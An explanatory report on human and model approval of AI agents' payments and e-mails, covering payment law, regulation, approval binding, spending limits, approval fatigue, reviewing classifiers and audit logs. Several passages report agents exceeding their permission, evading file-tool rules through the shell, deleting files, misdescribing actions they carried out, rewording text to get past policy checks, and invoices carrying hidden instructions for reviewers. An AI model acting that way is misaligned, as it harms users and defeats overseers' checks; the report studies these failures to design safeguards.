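Payment law determines whether the firm or its bank bears a loss. Contract law determines what the firm owes the supplier if the agent orders the wrong goods or accepts new terms.

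The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act is a model law from 1999. According to the law firm Proskauer, the District of Columbia and every US state except New York have adopted it. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no human knew about it or reviewed the terms. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it resulted from her act, and the official comments count the work of her software as her act. One of their examples is a computer that orders goods when stock reaches a set level.

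Section 10 covers errors, and it is easy to misread as protection for the agent's user. In fact, it protects an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with *somebody else's* electronic agent. A shopper might type 1,000 instead of 100 into an automated shop, for example. She can avoid the effect of the error if the shop's software gave her no opportunity to prevent or correct it, and if she does the following once she learns of it:

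1. She promptly tells the other party about the error and that she didn't intend the order.
2. She takes reasonable steps to return what she received, or destroys it if the other party tells her to.
3. She has not used the goods or benefited from them.

The parties can't remove this right by contract. However, the right doesn't arise if the shop shows a confirmation screen that lets the shopper correct the number. The drafters intended this to encourage shops to build such screens. State laws follow the model closely, as the Arizona Legislature's *44-7010. Effect of change or error* shows.

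This right doesn't help the manager if her own agent orders 1,000 parts instead of 100, because the comments treat a mistake by an electronic agent as a system error. She could still avoid the order if the firm and the supplier had agreed on a procedure for detecting errors, the firm had followed it, and the supplier had skipped a step that would have revealed the mistake. Otherwise she depends on her contract and the ordinary law of mistake. Her case would be stronger if the supplier had reason to know of the error, perhaps because the order was ten times the usual size.

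The Act also excludes bank wires. Even if the manager got out of the order, she would still have to recover the payment separately.

### What regulators have announced

The UK has produced the most detailed official statements so far, though they consist mostly of questions. In March 2026, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates payment firms, said it would consider whether payment rules need to change for AI agents. Payment Expert (2026) describes this as a notable step beyond the FCA's usual policy of applying existing rules to new technology. That month, the UK's competition authority also confirmed that existing consumer law applies to transactions made by agents, according to The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*.

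In July, the UK government began a consultation on payment services. It asked whether the provisions on consent, authentication and liability for unauthorised payments need updating for agents. The consultation closed on 6 October. PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reports that later in October the FCA announced plans for a framework covering an agent's identity, its delegated authority, accountability and the execution of its transactions.

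The FCA's November guidance is more practical. According to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026), financial firms should work out how to recognise a customer's agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. The FCA also asked firms to consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent, and what liabilities would follow if they did. A bank could reasonably respond by refusing such payments or making its customers bear the risk.

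California is examining whether major banks unfairly shift losses to customers who let AI agents into their accounts, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026). Federal banking agencies issued new guidance on managing the risks of models in April 2026, but *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that the guidance excludes agents. American Express also launched a protection for purchases made by agents in April, the first from a card scheme, according to the Payments Association.

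Until the rules are clearer, the manager's position depends a good deal on her bank account's terms, which she should read before connecting an agent to the account.

### Tying an approval to an amount and a payee

An approval protects the manager only if the payment that goes out is the one she approved. Approving "the payment run" gives her very little protection if the agent can still change an amount or an account number afterwards.

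European payment law has a rule called dynamic linking. When a customer authenticates an online payment, the bank must show her the amount and the payee, and the authentication code must be specific to both. If either changes, the code becomes invalid, so nobody can use a code for a $400 payment to one supplier to send $4,000 to another.

The rule also allows a single approval for a batch of payments, provided the code is specific to the batch's total and list of payees. This would suit the invoice run, since the manager could check one list of thirty suppliers. But the rule doesn't require the code to be specific to each supplier's amount, so swapping the amounts for two suppliers would leave both the total and the list unchanged. A safer harness would also tie the approval to each supplier's amount.

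The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a standard from Google, applies a similar idea to agents through mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what the user allows. If the user is present, she signs the exact purchase. Otherwise, the agent acts under an open mandate she signed earlier, which sets limits such as permitted payees and a budget. A bank or merchant can check the signature, so mandates could also supply the missing evidence of what the customer authorised.

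*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) tested AP2's reference software and several other approval systems. AP2 rejected every attempt to alter the amount or payee in a signed mandate. But its sample approval screen showed a name chosen by the merchant, while the mandate relied on the merchant's identifier, so two different payees could look the same to the user.

Other systems did not bind an approval as reliably to the specific action approved. The researchers could measure binding for eight approval mechanisms in software for building agents. Three passed, one passed in part, and four allowed the action to be changed after it was approved. With MCP's form for asking the user a question, payments of 10 to one account and 10,000 to another produced identical requests.

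As a reference design, the researchers built a gateway, which is a separate program between the agent and the outside world. It handles a payment as follows:

1. The agent asks the gateway to make the payment.
2. The gateway stores a complete description of the payment and computes a digest of it, a short code that would change if any detail did.
3. The user's phone shows her a card that the gateway has written from the stored description, without relying on the agent's account.
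4. If she approves, her phone signs a code based on the digest.
5. The gateway carries out the stored payment once, and ignores any different version the agent sends later.

In simulated trials, changing the details after approval always worked when the approval covered only the session and never worked with this gateway. Kodathala and colleagues say they expected the gateway's result because its design rules out such changes. The result is still useful because four of the eight mechanisms they measured lacked this protection.

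Binding doesn't help if the approver misunderstands what she is approving. The researchers tested 15 language models as approvers, a job that some agent products already give to a model. The models refused 30% of harmful requests when they saw only the agent's description, and 98% when they saw the gateway's card. They also refused 16% of harmless requests shown on the card, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text. The study included no human approvers, so it can't show how often the manager would notice a wrong account number.

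A payment can be wrong even when it is bound to the manager's approval and clearly displayed. If a fraudster puts his own account number on an invoice and the manager approves it, the gateway will ensure that the money goes to that account. The manager also needs to check the number against an independent record, such as the ledger. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the payee's name with the account number before a transfer and warn the payer of a mismatch.

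### A limit on the total

Requiring approval only for payments above a certain size does not limit total spending. If the manager lets the agent make payments of up to $500 without asking, the agent could spend $12,000 of the firm's money in thirty payments of $400 without approval.

Kodathala and colleagues tested this with payments that were each below the threshold. The payments passed in every trial when the gateway had no limit on the total, but with a limit, the excess never went through without approval. In AP2, too, a mandate's budget limits the total only if the software that uses the mandate keeps a running total of what the agent has spent. Otherwise, two payments that are each within the budget can both pass, even if together they exceed it.

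The remedy is to keep a running total of payments. With a limit of $2,000 a day, the first five payments of $400 would go through and the sixth would need approval. European law already has a similar rule for small online payments. Banks may skip authentication for payments of up to €30, but only until those payments total €100 or number five.

The right limit depends on the work. By default, the researchers' gateway requires a new approval once a user's agents have taken more than five actions or spent more than $200 within ten minutes, not counting actions that only read data. That might suit a personal shopping agent, but the invoice run contains 60 payments and letters, so the manager would face repeated requests. She would do better to approve the whole batch once, with a fixed total and list of payees.

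A limit on total spending also has to cover every way the agent can pay. If the bank account and the company card each have their own $2,000 limit, the agent can spend up to $4,000 of the firm's money.

### Deleting a message and undoing a disclosure

The thirty letters have no equivalent of a chargeback. Once a supplier has read a letter, deleting it doesn't undo the disclosure, and often the sender can't delete it. Microsoft Outlook's recall function, for instance, works only within the sender's organisation, so it can't retrieve a letter to a supplier. Some messaging apps let the sender delete a message from the recipient's phone, but the recipient may already have read it in a notification, and the app may show that the sender deleted something.

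Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a person can undo an erroneous transaction only if she has not benefited from what she received. According to the Act's comments, a person who returns information has still had access to it, and that access may count as a benefit. If it does, she can't undo the transaction.

"Undo send" delays a message rather than recalling it. Gmail holds each message for 5 to 30 seconds, depending on the user's settings, and the user can press "undo" to cancel it only during that time.

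A 30-second delay before an email is sent helps someone who notices a typing error as she presses "send", but it does little for a manager who isn't watching. If an agent emails thirty suppliers, one every 20 seconds, the job takes about ten minutes. By the time the agent reports that it has finished, at most the last two emails are still waiting to be sent. The delay may not apply to the agent, because it is a feature of the mail program that people use, and an agent that connects directly to the mail service can bypass it.

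The harness could impose its own longer delay, such as holding all letters until five o'clock. The manager would then have time to read them, if she knew they were waiting. But the agent's questions to suppliers would also be delayed, and so would any payment that depends on an answer.

### What a correction can do

After the agent sends a letter, the manager can usually correct it only by sending another. The second letter is compensation, because the first stays in place. It can correct a wrong delivery date, unless the supplier has already sent a lorry, but it can't undo a disclosure. If the agent told one supplier what another charges, the manager can ask the recipient to delete the letter and keep its contents confidential, but she has to rely on their goodwill or a contract.

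A correction may also fail to cancel the letter's legal effect. If the agent offered a supplier faster payment in return for a discount, the manager can normally withdraw the offer until the supplier accepts it. But if the supplier made the offer and the agent accepted it, the firm may already have a contract, since section 14 doesn't require anyone to have reviewed the agent's message. The manager could then only ask the supplier to renegotiate.

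Approval before sending matters more for a letter than for a card payment, because so little can be done once a letter is sent. It also has to cover more than a payee and an amount. In one of Kodathala and colleagues' tests, a user asked an agent to send a report to her boss, and the agent's e-mail was also addressed to an undisclosed recipient. All 15 models approved the e-mail when they read the agent's description, which left out the extra recipient, but all of them refused it when the approval card listed every recipient.

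The researchers also tried an approval screen that showed only the payee and the amount, as a bank might. Simulated approvers let through 20% of attacks with this screen and 6% with the full card, because the shorter screen didn't show a harmful e-mail's text or extra recipients. The researchers assumed the simulated approvers' error rates, so the size of the gap means little, but people can't check what a screen leaves out either. To approve a letter properly, the manager has to see every recipient, the full text and any attachments, and the harness has to send exactly that version.

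## Asking for approval before an action

Once a supplier has read a letter or accepted a wire transfer, the manager has few good remedies, so the best time to catch a mistake is before the agent acts. A checkpoint is a point where the agent must stop until a person or another system approves the next action. The harness has to enforce the stop, so Summer Yue's instruction to wait was not a checkpoint.

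Anyone who sets up a checkpoint has to make four choices:

1. Which actions trigger it, such as every tool call, every payment or only payments to a new account.
2. What the approver sees.
3. Who decides: the user, a colleague or another AI model.
4. What happens if nobody answers.

A trigger is easy to get around if it depends on which command an agent uses rather than what the command does. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of coding agents that had damaged, deleted or leaked files, or had flaws that could let this happen. In 77 of the reports, rules on the harness's file tools failed because the agent could also use the shell, a general-purpose command line. If the harness blocks the built-in deletion tool, the agent can run a deletion command in the shell, and if the harness blocks that command too, the agent can delete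 the file with a line of Python. Similarly, a checkpoint on the bank's payment tool wouldn't stop the manager's agent from paying by card on a supplier's website.

The fourth choice is what the harness does when nobody answers. If a request arrives while the manager is at lunch, the harness can wait, refuse the action, or go ahead after a set time. If it goes ahead, the request is only a notification and gives no protection while she is away. Waiting is safer, but a late payment may incur a fee, and one unanswered question can hold up the other 29 invoices unless the harness sets that invoice aside and continues. For reversible actions, Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, suggests a short countdown, after which the action goes ahead unless the user cancels it. This would suit a ledger entry but not a wire transfer, which is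 hard to reverse.

### Four ways to give approval

The manager could approve the invoice run in several ways:

| Method | What she decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | 60 payments and letters, or all 180 calls | Her attention runs out |
| Approval of a plan | One plan, before the agent starts | The plan leaves out whatever the agent has yet to discover |
| Standing rules | A few rules, before the agent starts | The rules have to fit cases she hasn't seen |
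| A reviewing model | Nothing, or only the cases the model passes on | The model makes mistakes, and she may not notice them |

Plan approval, in which the user approves the agent's plan before it starts, spares the user most of the interruptions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, gives the coding agent Devin as an example. But a manager can't tell from a plan to "match the invoices, pay them and write to the suppliers" that one invoice has a different account number, because the agent hasn't opened it yet. She would learn more if the harness let the agent read and match everything first, and then showed her the complete list of payments to approve, with each payee and amount fixed.

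The survey also found that products tend to show the most detail in the types of approval request they make least often. Detailed previews usually accompany file edits and plans. Most requests in commercial products concern a single command, and the user sees only that command on one line. A few products ask "Allow this action?" without giving any context.

Standing rules settle decisions in advance, but the harness has to recognise which actions a rule covers. To do this, Yan built a program in which an AI model reads each tool's description and sorts the tool into plain categories, such as spending money or deleting something. In a simulation of "never" rules, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped, and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Referring doubtful cases to the user lowered the first figure to 11% but raised the second to 7%. The test deliberately included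 ambiguous tools, but Yan still considers the program too unreliable to be a security boundary on its own.

### When asking is worth the cost

Suppose the agent is about to act, and the chance that the action is wrong is p. Let L be the loss that nobody could recover afterwards. Without a checkpoint, the expected loss is p × L. If a reviewer catches a wrong action with probability d, the expected loss falls to p × (1 − d) × L. The checkpoint therefore saves p × d × L on average. If asking costs c, in time and delay, it pays when

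p × d × L > c.

The value of asking for approval depends on how carefully the person reads the request. Suppose an agent asks a manager to approve a $2,000 wire transfer that has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the review takes one minute of her time, which costs $1 at $60 an hour. If she catches 60% of wrong payments, asking saves an expected 0.01 × 0.6 × $2,000 = $12. If she approves almost everything and catches only 5%, it saves an expected $1, which only covers the cost of her time.

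In this rule, L is smaller when a mistake is easier to reverse. If the manager paid by card and could expect to recover 90% of a mistaken payment, L would be $200 and asking would be worth $1.20. For a ledger entry that she could correct for $1, asking is worth less than a cent. A disclosure in a letter is much harder to price, but she can still judge whether it would be worse than losing $2,000.

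Under this rule, with p = 1%, d = 0.6 and c = $1, asking is worthwhile when more than about $167 is at stake. If the agent made a tenth as many mistakes, the threshold would rise to about $1,670. But p varies between payments. If the account number on an invoice differs from the one in the ledger, the chance of a mistake might be 20%, and asking would be worthwhile for any loss above about $8. A checkpoint that takes such warning signs into account is therefore better than one based only on the amount.

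Reviewers also refuse actions that are correct. Let f be the chance that the reviewer refuses a correct action and B the cost of doing so. Asking then pays when

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × B.

On the best screen that Hossain and colleagues tested, people refused about 76% of unsafe requests and 14% of legitimate ones. If the manager refused at the same rates, the checkpoint would save an average of 0.01 × 0.76 × $2,000 = $15.20 per payment. If each wrong refusal cost $50 in late fees and phone calls, wrong refusals would cost an average of 0.99 × 0.14 × $50 = $6.93 per payment. After the $1 cost of asking, she would still gain about $7 per payment. If a wrong refusal cost more than about $102, she would do better not to ask. A reviewer who expects only one wrong payment in a hundred would probably refuse both unsafe and legitimate requests less often than these rates.

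The formula treats each request separately, but all the requests draw on the same person's attention. Suppose each of the thirty payments is for $2,000, leaving aside wrong refusals and any harm from letters. If only payments need approval and the manager catches 60% of the wrong ones, the checkpoints save 30 × $12 = $360 and cost $30. If all 180 calls need approval and her catch rate drops to 20%, the checkpoints save 30 × $4 = $120 and cost $180. The drop to 20% is an assumption, but the example shows how a prompt about a harmless search can take up a minute of the manager's time and also make her less likely to notice a wrong payment later.

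### How often to interrupt a long run

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, studied the timing of users' checks on agents. They tried nine agents, and most ran from start to finish, pausing only when they couldn't continue, for instance because they needed a login. In a preliminary study, seven of the eight people who supervised agents this way disliked checking only at the end.

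When these people found a wrong result, they usually went back through the steps to find the first error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while the agent redid everything from that step onwards. Each check takes time, but if checks are rare, the user has more steps to search and the agent has more to redo. Zhou and colleagues' model finds the schedule with the shortest expected total time. If the user has verified everything up to step i and next checks at step j, the expected time to finish the task is

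T(i, j) = t + P × V(j) + Σₘ Qₘ × [D(i, m) + K(m) + R(m, j) + V(m − 1)].

Here t is the time the check takes, and P is the chance that all the steps from i + 1 to j are correct. Qₘ is the chance that the first error is at step m, and the sum runs over steps i + 1 to j. D is the time to find the error, K the time to explain the correction, and R the time to redo steps m to j. V(k) is the shortest expected time to finish from a verified step k. The program works backwards from the end of the task to find the best next check from each step.

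In one example with five steps, the first two are correct 70% of the time and the last three 85% to 90% of the time. From the first step, the model schedules checks after the second, third and fifth steps. The last gap is longer because the later steps are more reliable.

Zhou and colleagues then compared this schedule with a single check at the end. The 48 participants supervised a simulated agent that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. The intermediate checks cut the average time per task by 13.54%, from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds, and 81% of participants preferred them. Nearly all of the saving came from early errors, for which the total time fell by about 29%. It fell by about 2% for errors in the middle and rose by 4.5% for late ones, because a late error leaves little to redo.

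Six of each person's seven trials contained an error, so the benefit would be smaller with a more reliable agent. The model also assumes that the user always recognises an error at a checkpoint (d = 1). In the preliminary study, participants missed an error in 5 of 40 trials. The most common error there was a mismatch between the action an agent described and the one it carried out. For example, one agent's list of steps gave 4 July as the date it had clicked, but the screenshot showed 9 July.

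More importantly for payments, the model counts only time, as if an agent could repair every error by trying again. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that future versions include other losses and always require a check before high-stakes actions. In the invoice run, the manager should check the first few matched invoices to save time, in case the agent is making a mistake that it will repeat, and check again just before the money leaves to prevent losses. She could do this with two interruptions, one after three invoices and one when the whole list of payments is ready.

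### An experiment with three kinds of approval

In August 2026, Yan tested approval of each action, review by a model, and standing rules with 113 people in the United States who didn't work in the software industry. Each participant supervised an assistant that proposed 18 actions over a simulated day of trip preparation. Eleven were necessary for what the user had asked, such as booking a ride to the airport, and seven were overreach, such as reading the user's private messages.

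One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a reviewing model had already sorted the actions, allowing eight and referring ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Actions outside those categories went ahead automatically.

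| | Approval of each action | Reviewing model | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | about 40% |
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who approved each action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than people with the reviewing model (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Their rules led to fewer requests but didn't reliably save time, because writing the rules took time.

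The rules left most decisions open. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow", and almost half the group chose "ask" for all four categories. In the rules group, 148 cases of overreach went ahead, and participants had personally approved 133 of them. These are the shares of requests that people approved:

| Overreach | Approval of each action | Reviewing model | Own rules |
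|---|---|---|---|
| Phone the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

These rates somewhat exaggerate the difference. Participants who had chosen "never" for a category received no requests about it, so the last column leaves out some of the most cautious people. But the overall blocking rate of about 40% includes everything "never" rules stopped, so this selection can't explain the result.

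The experiment doesn't show why people with rules approved more. They may have felt that they had already taken precautions, or they may have read "ask" as a weak form of consent. Broad categories were probably part of the problem, since a rule against spending money would also have blocked the ride to the airport. But both actions in the private-information category were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without interfering with the task. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never" for that category, while 23 chose "ask". They didn't know what would come up that day, so "ask" was a reasonable choice, but it meant they had to rely on their judgement in the moment.

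The reviewing model referred every case of overreach to the participants, so all the failures in that group came from people approving those cases.

These approvals may not all have been failures. A person who approves travel insurance has arguably just authorised it, and few people would object to a call to confirm a flight. Some approvals look less deliberate. Before the simulated day, participants had answered questions about similar actions. In 56 cases, someone in the rules group had answered "never" but later received a request because their rule was "ask", and they approved 24 of those requests. They may have had good reasons to change their minds, but an interface that relies on approval can't tell whether someone reconsidered or just clicked in a hurry.

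No real money or messages were at stake, and the session took about 11 minutes, so the results may not carry over to long-term use. Yan at first assigned people to the three groups at random, but later recruited more people only for the rules group, which was smaller than the others, so the assignment wasn't fully random. Among the first 100 submissions, before the extra recruitment, the differences were slightly larger, at 25.0 and 19.0 points, but that analysis included only 16 people from the rules group.

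Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, although the rules group blocked less. The manager therefore shouldn't take her feeling of control as evidence that her approvals protect the firm.

### Fatigue and unreadable requests

Yan's participants answered at most 18 requests, but people who use agents every day face many more and often respond by reading less. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?*, one of whom complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". They then surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

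These accounts are self-reported and probably understate the problem. However, in the same survey, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete something or to gain more privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. If they do this in practice, d is higher for the requests that matter most.

Salerno and colleagues also cite a finding that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests. By itself, this figure is weak evidence of approval fatigue, though it is often used that way, because even a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if 1% were wrong. Measuring fatigue requires knowing which requests were wrong and whether users refused them.

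Failed user review was a contributing cause in 105 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, dated February 2024 to March 2026. In 80 of the 105, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval request didn't explain what the action would do (a few reports had both problems). Failures of the harness, which contributed to 218 reports, and mistakes by the model, which contributed to 168, were more common causes.

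Some approval requests are hard for even a careful reader to understand. In one example, a user asked Codex to replace a word in a file, and Codex asked for permission to run a script that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched for the result. The harness could have shown the one-word change in a single line. The request also included an option to stop asking about that type of editing command. Other requests look simpler than they are. "Run python3 setup.py" seems routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains to run.

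Restrictive settings can also lead people to remove protection. One user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Of the incidents in which Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user recovered the files, 40% involved some permanent loss. These incidents show why an agent developer might want to rely less on users, but the collection contains only problems that people reported, so it can't show how often approvals fail.

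### Letting another model decide

Anthropic built Claude Code's auto mode because of approval fatigue, according to its article *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Claude Code used to ask by default before every file change and shell command. In auto mode, Claude makes these decisions instead, and safeguards check each action before it runs, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. The check is done by a classifier, a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked.

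In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code on several of its plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Auto mode still applies users' own rules before its classifier, except rules broad enough to allow almost anything, such as permission to run any Python program.

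Anthropic also says that auto mode is safer than the way a typical user handles permission requests. It compared the classifier's decisions with what developers approve when they click through prompts. This is the right comparison for choosing a default, since most people won't read every request. But it is an easy standard to beat, and it doesn't show that the classifier is better than an attentive reviewer. The evidence also comes mainly from Anthropic, which sells the product, although it says that outside researchers contributed.

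According to the security company Backslash Security, Anthropic reports that the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of legitimate actions and misses 17% of "overeager" ones, where the agent goes beyond what the user intended. In the rule above, f is therefore 0.004 and d is 0.83. Both look better than the results of Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, but the actions were different, and a classifier trained for programming might do worse on invoices. Even at a 0.4% error rate, a run of 180 legitimate calls has about an even chance of at least one wrong block, if errors are independent.

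A reviewing model could also filter actions for a human. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions and 10 are overreach. At those error rates, the classifier would flag about 12 actions, and about eight of them would be overreach. A person could read 12 requests carefully and would have a reason to stay alert, since most of them would be overreach.

Yan's results suggest caution about this arrangement. Participants in that study received ten requests, seven of which were overreach, and approved 46% of the overreach. If a reviewer approved the classifier's catches at the same rate, she would let nearly four of the eight through. Blocking every flagged action without asking her would protect her better, but it would also wrongly block about four actions. This rough calculation combines two very different studies, but it shows that adding a human can weaken a checkpoint if the human can overrule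 a correct refusal. The harness could avoid this by requiring more than a click to overrule a refusal, such as having the manager type the account number from the ledger.

Users also need to know when a model is deciding for them. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tested five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. They found that the commercial agents tended either to ask the user constantly or to leave the decision to a model that the user could barely see or control.

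In one test, the Claude chatbot created an e-mail draft without asking, even though it was set to "Needs approval". The browser's technical log showed that the system had marked the action as needing no approval. The user could stop this only by blocking the tool or withdrawing access to it. In ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, the researchers found no way to set permissions. Codex let users switch its reviewing model on or off, but only for all tools at once. These products change quickly and their code isn't public, so the details may no longer hold.

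Only six of the 21 proposals from researchers clearly let users change or withdraw permissions later. None combined low user effort, precisely defined rules, and enforcement that doesn't depend on a model's judgement. Michael and Roesner note that attackers can adapt to get past models used as guards. A fraudster who hides instructions in an invoice could address them to the reviewing model as well as the agent.

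### Explaining failures and preventing them

Most of this evidence covers which actions people or models approve and provides little information about how much harm their decisions prevent. Measuring that requires knowing what would have happened without the intervention. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) replayed agents' work to find this out for models acting as reviewers.

They built a simulation of an online shop's back office, where agents issued refunds, handled product recalls and corrected stock records. A program checked whether the final records were exactly right. For the live test, the researchers selected 87 recorded runs, 62 that had failed and 25 that had succeeded, and gave them to five supervising models. The test worked as follows:

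1. The supervisor followed the run without knowing how it would end.
2. Before each irreversible action (such as a refund, a cancellation or an e-mail), it saw the pending action and everything the agent had done so far.
3. It could let the action proceed or replace it with another one, but could intervene only once per run.
4. If it intervened, the researchers restored the earlier state, carried out the replacement and let the original agent finish the job. They did this five times.
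5. They also replayed the agent's original action five times from the same point, as a placebo.

The score is the success rate with the replacement minus the success rate with the placebo. Subtracting the placebo rate keeps a supervisor from getting credit when an agent would have succeeded on a second try without help. When the researchers restarted failed runs at a random step and changed nothing, the agents succeeded 27.7% of the time.

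A related test, in which models proposed a correction after seeing the whole failed run, shows how the score works. In one run, an agent had sent a customer an incomplete e-mail. Several models proposed a better e-mail at that step, and the agent then succeeded five times out of five, compared with one out of five with the placebo, a gain of 80 points. Another model proposed changing the amount of the preceding refund. The agent then failed every time, compared with three successes out of five with the placebo, a loss of 60 points.

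The table shows the results of the live test. The net score covers all 87 runs and subtracts 5 points for each intervention to account for the disruption it causes.

| Supervisor | Net score | Gain on failing runs | Interventions in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 29.1 | 45.5 | 2 of 25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27.5 | 43.5 | 3 of 25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 21.7 | 35.5 | 1 of 25 |
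| GPT-6 Luna | 19.7 | 32.9 | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.1 | 30.6 | 3 of 25 |

Every supervisor intervened in at least 59 of the 62 failing runs, so the supervisors differed mainly in whether their interventions helped. Only three of the ten pairwise differences between them were statistically reliable. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model that anyone can download, did about as well as the best-performing supervisor, so checking every irreversible action may be affordable.

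GPT-6.1 Sol had the lowest score, although it was among the best at explaining failures afterwards. Its corrections raised the success rate by 45.2 points when it reviewed whole runs already known to have failed, but by only 30.6 points in the live test on the same runs. Canale and Soulis found that it tended to intervene early, and that 81% of its interventions in failing runs made the agent read something, such as a document or an order, compared with 41% to 48% for the other supervisors. After such an early reminder, the agent still had to make the later decision itself and could repeat its mistake.

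Only one of the four models that took both tests showed this result. The other three showed no reliable difference between explaining failures and preventing them. The agents were small models working in a single simulated business, and the researchers chose failures that the agents tended to repeat. More than two-thirds of the runs were going to fail, whereas real approvers mostly see correct actions.

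No humans took part, so the test doesn't show that people who are good at investigating mistakes are bad at approving actions. But the difference it identifies between the two jobs also applies to people. Unlike an investigator, who knows that something went wrong, an approver has to decide whether anything is wrong. The manager might find a changed account number in ten minutes once a supplier complains that the money never arrived, yet approve the same payment when it is one of thirty on a list. A firm that wants to know how good its approvers are should therefore test them on live requests, for example by adding a few deliberately wrong payments that the harness won't send.

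Unlike the supervising models, human approvers get tired, but they may also know things that aren't in the record, such as that a supplier has just changed banks. Their task is also easier in one respect, because the manager only has to refuse a doubtful payment and can then phone the supplier, while the models had a single chance to find a replacement that would put the whole run right.

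## Audit logs

Suppose the manager approved a wrong payment, and three weeks later the supplier complains that its money never arrived. To investigate, she needs an audit log, a lasting record of actions, their context and approvals from which somebody can reconstruct the run. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, list three questions that an investigator should be able to answer from such a record:

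1. What happened?
2. Did it comply with the rules?
3. Who or what was responsible?

A debugging trace often covers the same events as an audit log, but a developer uses it to find out why a program failed. It may therefore contain every prompt but not the name of the person who approved a payment, and the developer can delete it once the program works.

Live monitoring checks actions as they happen and doesn't have to keep a record. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) compares it to a filter that deletes harmful messages in a chat app without storing the chat. Monitoring can stop a payment, which an audit log can't do. But it catches only problems that a person or program recognises at once, and the manager's wrong payment looked fine at the time.

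### Five conditions

Nian and colleagues argue that an audit can reach a defensible verdict only if five conditions hold:

| Condition | What the investigator asks | How the invoice log could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable actions | What did the agent do? | It lists a payment without the account number |
| Coverage of the whole run | In what circumstances? | It omits a first attempt that the harness blocked |
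| Checkable policy | Did the action comply with the rules? | It omits a detail that a rule depends on |
| Attributable responsibility | Who was behind the action? | It names the payment tool but not the agent or the person who set the task |
| Protected evidence | Is the record trustworthy? | Anyone at the firm can edit it without leaving a sign |

Each condition has two measures. Actions need two because a log can leave out whole events or only some of their details. Coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log, and fidelity is the share of necessary details that the log records for those actions. Suppose an investigator needs the time, amount, account and result of each of the thirty payments. A log that lists every payment but gives only the time has 100% coverage and 25% fidelity. A log that lists only fifteen payments, but with all four details for each, has 50% coverage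 and 100% fidelity.

The circumstances of an action can change its meaning. In an example from Nian and colleagues, an agent sends an e-mail that a person has approved, after a policy check blocked an earlier version and the agent changed the text. The final e-mail looks proper, and an investigator who sees only that e-mail can't tell whether the agent fixed a problem or got around a rule. If the log shows no blocked attempts, she can't tell whether there were none or the harness didn't record them. Recording the start and end of each phase might help, though Nian and colleagues treat this as an open problem.

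Nian and colleagues call a run auditable if seven of the ten measures meet thresholds that suit the deployment. The other three, such as the time needed to verify the log, describe the quality of an audit and the effort it takes, but don't affect whether the run counts as auditable. They give no guidance on setting the thresholds, so for now the framework is more useful as a checklist than as a test. The claim that all five conditions are necessary is also a little too strong. If a bank statement confirms a payment, the manager can rely on that log entry even if anyone could have edited the log.

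### One missing field

Suppose the firm has a rule that the finance director must approve every payment above $1,000. The harness's log contains entries like these:

| Time | Amount | Account | Approved | Approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:14 | $2,000 | Ending 9052 | Yes | (no such field) |
| 10:16 | $1,450 | Ending 3310 | Yes | (no such field) |

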